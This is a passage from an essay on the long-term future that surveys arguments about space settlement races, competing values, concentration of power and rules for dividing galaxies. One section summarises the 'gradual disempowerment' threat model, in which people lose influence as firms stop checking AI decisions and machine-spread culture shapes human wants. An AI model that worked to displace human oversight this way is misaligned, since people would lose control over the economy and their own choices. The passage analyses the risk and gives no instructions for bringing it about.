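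*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives another reason to expect little waste. If probes fly straight to distant galaxies, there are too few rounds of settlement for selection to have much effect. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely travel, so extra resources are of little use once probes can reach that speed. If people could convert matter perfectly into energy, the mass of one solar system could send 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10²² stars at 96% of the speed of light. Sandberg reports 5,400 tonnes, but his formula gives ten times as much. Either amount would be plenty.

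Sandberg is more worried about conflict. Energy may achieve far more in the distant future, when the universe is colder, and he estimates that using it too early could reduce what it achieves by a factor of 10³⁰. Owners who feared an attack would have a reason to use all their energy immediately. So even a race that itself burned very little energy could destroy most of the possible value, at least on a linear view.

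### Values that put people at a disadvantage

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. Rivals who all want galaxies to use would all prefer an agreement to stop burning them for speed, so better ways of making and enforcing promises might solve that problem. But an agreement can't satisfy someone who wants to burn galaxies for its own sake, because slowing down would mean giving up what she wants.

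Shulman's reply relies on Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and then use the resources differently. Carlsmith describes several ways this could fail. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that they would find unacceptable. They may have fragile human bodies to protect when their rivals don't, or they may stop to think about what is good while their rivals are already gaining resources.

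The danger also depends on whether defence in space is easier than attack. Sandberg argues that a defender could destroy a star's resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a loss. That threat would deter an invader who wanted to use the resources, but not one who was content to see them destroyed. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so expects unrestrained competition with locust-like groups to lose roughly 20% of the value, though nobody has tested either guess.

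Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to stop locust-like groups from arising or becoming powerful. He finds this frightening because it might mean controlling who can create new minds, build weapons or settle space.

He also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent to design spaceships, and they might also be conscious. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) argues that human values evolved through competition for scarce resources. Competition can therefore produce creatures who love their children and help their friends. But those creatures had to raise children and often needed one another, and machines that can copy themselves might not need to raise children or rely on each other.

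### Competition among firms and states

Competition on Earth could take choices away from people long before anyone reaches another star. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize it. A firm whose managers check every decision by its AI systems will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so it has to stop checking or lose business. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and follow rules about their treatment, while few such taxes or rules apply to machines. And people who expect machines to take over a job have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

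Today's economy serves people largely because firms need their work and their money. Household spending is about 70% of American GDP. If that need fades, the milder outcome is what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich or even get richer, but almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. There could then be a vast surplus that no person directs. In the more severe outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

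Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but one that machines spread could survive without any human followers. People who still owned resources might also come to want whatever AI-made culture encouraged. They would be free to direct their share of the surplus, but might direct it toward aims they would not otherwise have chosen.

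*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But mass unemployment or a disaster could lead voters to stop the process while they still had the power to. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway politicians and public opinion against such limits. Voters would therefore have the best chance of success if they acted before most people had felt much harm.

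Competition also puts less pressure on how owners spend their profits than on how firms operate. A firm that refuses to use AI might fail within a few years, but an owner who gives away 1% of her returns falls behind very slowly. If capital earns 10% a year, a rival who started with the same fortune and reinvested everything would be only about 10% richer than her after a century. After 10,000 years, he would be about 9,000 times as rich as her. Owners could therefore keep directing a small share of their returns for a long time despite intense competition, and growth might end before competition eliminated the practice.

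*Beyond Existential Risk* is more optimistic and expects future people to understand these pressures well enough to coordinate against them. But someone would have to enforce an agreement that restrains every firm and state, and whoever gained the power to do so might keep it.

### When one person or state takes control

Fast growth could also let one country overtake all the others. If two economies started at the same size, and one doubled every year while the other doubled every two years, the first would be 32 times as large as the second after a decade. Within a country, machines could let a leader rule without depending on citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

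A single ruler would greatly reduce the range of values that influence the future. If one person in 1,000 holds a particular moral view, a ruler chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of holding it, whereas equal ownership would guarantee people with that view 0.1% of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, these prospects are equally good.

Trade makes divided ownership better, because it could multiply the altruists' share, and a single ruler has nobody to trade with. The difference is much larger on some views that put an upper limit on value. If 0.1% of resources were enough to come close to that limit, divided ownership would achieve nearly all the possible value, provided that other owners did little harm. A single ruler chosen at random would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing the altruists' aim, and someone who seizes control of the world is probably more ruthless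 than average.

Some people still expect a single ruler to choose well eventually. She would have no rivals to race against or fear. With advanced technology, she could live as long as she liked and take advice from AI systems wiser than any philosopher. Once she had satisfied her personal wants, even a weak wish to do good might determine how she used the rest of her resources. Anyone who thinks that learning what is good makes people want to do it will find this argument especially convincing.

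But she might avoid learning what is good, like the immortal dictator in *Beyond Existential Risk*. She could choose AI advisers that always agreed with her, and nobody would have the power to replace them. The paper adds that even a ruler with strong moral aims might use the universe's resources to build endless temples to her god. Without competitors, she could correct her mistakes, but she could also keep making them forever. The paper therefore recommends that no single country or company dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI.

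### Why early decisions could last

Past rulers couldn't control the distant future because they died, their heirs had other ideas, and rivals conquered what they had built. MacAskill thinks that decisions with permanent effects are likely soon, because people will gain more control over the future and fewer disruptions will undo what they decide. Machines can keep their instructions unchanged, as Shulman's probes do. If technology eventually stops improving, challengers will also be unable to win by developing better weapons.

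Once people settled other stars, distance would make some decisions final even if no one enforced them. According to Hanson, the crucial period for coordination begins when competing groups can first settle other stars. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, people there could send faster, better-equipped ships to overtake anyone who broke the rules. Once that growth slowed, distant settlers would be increasingly hard to catch. Sandberg also warns that people would have to agree on good rules before losing contact with the settlers.

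Carlsmith is less sure that anyone could control events for so long. A lasting authority would have to prevent conflict among its members, deal with surprises, and let people learn and change without losing the values it was meant to protect. Permanent ownership would be easier to achieve than permanent control, because thousands of settlers could each keep their own star even if no central authority survived.

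### Rules for dividing space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but has no rule for dividing other stars or galaxies. Four simple rules for dividing them would lead to very different results.

| Rule | Who gains | What people could lose | What becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The richest and fastest groups | Resources burned in a race, and time to think | The first settlers' claims and instructions |
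| Equal shares for everyone alive | Present people, especially the poor | Good uses that present people don't care about | Today's population as the original owners |
| Shares reserved for later generations | People and digital minds who don't exist yet | Resources that trustees misuse | The definition of who counts as a person |
| A delay for reflection | Anyone who would lose a race now | A few galaxies a year, or many if someone cheats | Little, unless the enforcers keep their power |

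Under *first come, first served*, the richest group has a large advantage. It can send the same probes to the same places as its rivals, but faster, because it has more energy. A poorer group can win only if it surprises the richer one or the richer one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and arrives in 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars too.

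If this rule let whoever controlled the most capable AI systems claim most of the universe, it would also give developers even more reason to hurry and spend less on safety.

If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, *equal shares* would give each of 8 billion people 2.5 of them. A wide range of values would have some influence, and people could trade. But everyone born later would depend on gifts, inheritance or purchases from the original owners, which critics call a tyranny of the present. Defenders reply that anyone who wants to provide for future people can do so from their own share. The best answer is that a person who didn't know whether she would be born early or late would be very unlikely to agree to give everything to those born early. Announcing this rule in advance would also give groups a reason to have more children or win more converts before the cut-off date.

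If people could sell their galaxies, many might sell them cheaply before they understood what the galaxies were worth. Banning sales would protect these people, but it would also prevent trades that might let a minority with good values achieve far more.

*Reserving shares for later generations* would avoid giving everything to people alive now. But if every new mind received a share, an owner could copy one digital mind a billion times and collect a billion shares. A fixed limit for each generation would prevent this. If each generation could claim 1% of what remained, about 37% would be left after 100 generations. Trustees would have to keep to the limit throughout that time and decide which digital minds counted as people.

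A *delay for reflection* would lose only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies if everyone kept to it. Waiting can even help settlers who care only about arriving as soon as possible. Sandberg calculates that, for a target a billion light years away, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a probe faster by about a billionth of the speed of light.

MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures were still possible. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space could give people time to reach it.

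But a ban would give the weaker groups a reason to cheat. Once technology stopped improving, the richest group would win any open race, so its rivals would do better to launch early and in secret. A single self-copying probe might be enough to start claiming a galaxy, so inspectors would have to monitor every site that could launch one. Ending the ban would be difficult too. If it expired automatically, everyone would prepare for a race starting on that date. If it lasted until everyone agreed on a division, any one government could block settlement indefinitely.

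People could also combine the rules, for example by dividing the Milky Way equally now and postponing decisions about every other galaxy. Each of 8 billion people would receive about 12 times the Sun's power output, and the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies would remain unclaimed. Most people would then have little reason to break the ban. But anyone who still wanted more could use the power of a dozen suns to launch probes, and the galaxy would be too large for inspectors to watch.
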